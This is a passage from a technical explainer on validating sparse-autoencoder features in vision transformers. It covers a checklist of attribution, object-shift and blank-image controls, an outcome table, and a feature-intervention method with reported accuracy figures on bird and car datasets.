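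*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) also uses blank images when it tests whether adding spatial directions to the activations of vision-language models changes their answers. On the original images, the effect was 0.156 for a Qwen model and 0.168 for LLaVA. On blank images, it was within about 0.04 of zero, which is no more than noise. The sample was small, but the drop indicates that the effect depends on what the image shows.

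### A procedure for checking a feature

These checks take more work than computing a score, but they don't have to cover the whole dictionary. A researcher who has matched one feature to each of ADE20K's 150 classes could check those 150 features on 20 images each, which requires 3,000 attribution maps. The images should differ from those used for the matching and include some on which the feature is only weakly active.

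1. **Compare the activation map with the attribution map.** Compute the share of each that lies inside the object's mask. If 80% of the activation but only 20% of the attribution is inside, most of the evidence comes from the surroundings. Insertion and deletion tests can then confirm that the patches highlighted by the attribution map matter.
2. **Move the object.** Shift or crop the photograph, or paste the object elsewhere in it, and see whether the map follows. The shift should be a whole number of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes an early feature for L-shaped corners that activates only when a corner lines up with the patch grid, so a shift of half a patch could silence a perfectly good feature.
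3. **Remove the object but keep the background.** A feature for the object should disappear, and a feature for the background should remain.
4. **Run blank and shuffled controls.** Encode a blank image and look for activations that remain, then rearrange a photograph's patches and see whether the map stays in place. If the evidence comes from a probe, read the same patches in the blank image too.

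The second step is easy to quantify with F1. Suppose a feature is active on a 4 by 4 block of patches over a dog, and the dog is three patches further right in the second photograph. If the activation map moves with the dog, the new map has an F1 of 1 against the old map shifted by three patches, and 0.25 against the unshifted old map. If the feature encodes position, these values are reversed. Comparing only the patches whose content appears in both photographs avoids errors from new content at the edges.

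A feature that responds to the blank image might encode position, or it might be a feature for plain walls. If it encodes position, its activation map will stay the same when the patches of a photograph are rearranged. Rearranging the patches also breaks up objects, so a feature that detects dogs may stop activating. Moving the whole dog is a fairer test of that feature.

The outcomes have different consequences for a spatial score and for the claim that the feature represents an object:

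| Outcome | Spatial score | Claim about the object |
|---|---|---|
| Activation and attribution both lie on the object, and the map follows it | The overlap reflects the image's content | Supported, although the feature may represent only a part or property of the object |
| Activation lies on the object but attribution lies elsewhere | The overlap is real, but doesn't locate the evidence | Doubtful; a "boat" feature may depend on water |
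| Activation lies off the object, but removing the object silences the feature | Low overlap understates the connection, and high overlap with the background misleads | The feature depends on the object, but doesn't mark its location |
| The map stays in place when the object moves or the patches change places | The score reflects where the object usually appears | Not supported; the feature probably encodes position |
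| A probe does equally well on a blank image | The probe's accuracy is no evidence about content | Untested |

The first outcome shows that a feature responds to the object, but not that training the dictionary was necessary. If the claim is about the SAE and not just one useful feature, the same steps should also be run on the frozen-decoder baseline.

### When two features share a map

Two features can be active at the same patches, depend on the same evidence and still represent different things. On a bird's speckled breast, one feature may respond to whether there are spots and another to how dense they are. Neither activation nor attribution can distinguish the two features if both properties come from the same pixels.

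*From Activation to Intervention* addresses this by changing the feature and turning the result back into a picture. It selects the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's activation and multiplies the feature's value there by a chosen factor $\gamma$. If the patch's vector is $h$, the feature's value is $z$ and its dictionary direction is $w$, the new vector is

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z\,w.$$

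Setting $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. A separate pretrained decoder then generates an image from the new vectors. The SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect this image because the formula modifies the original vector. If the spots become denser as $\gamma$ rises, the feature probably represents density.

To test whether these pictures help, the paper gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new images activates it more. Chance is 50%. For DINOv3 features on a dataset of North American birds, the language model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the feature's top images, with the active regions marked. Adding the generated pictures raised this to 68.2%, adding images with low activations instead raised it to 73.0%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%.

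The generated pictures raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points over the combination of high- and low-activation images on three datasets of birds and cars, with both backbones. On ImageNet, they lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for DINOv3 and raised it by 0.4 for SigLIP 2. The pictures may therefore be most useful for fine distinctions, such as those between similar birds. Adding low-activation images is a first step that takes less compute, and it improved on high-activation images alone by 1.7 to 6.9 points in all eight combinations of dataset and backbone.
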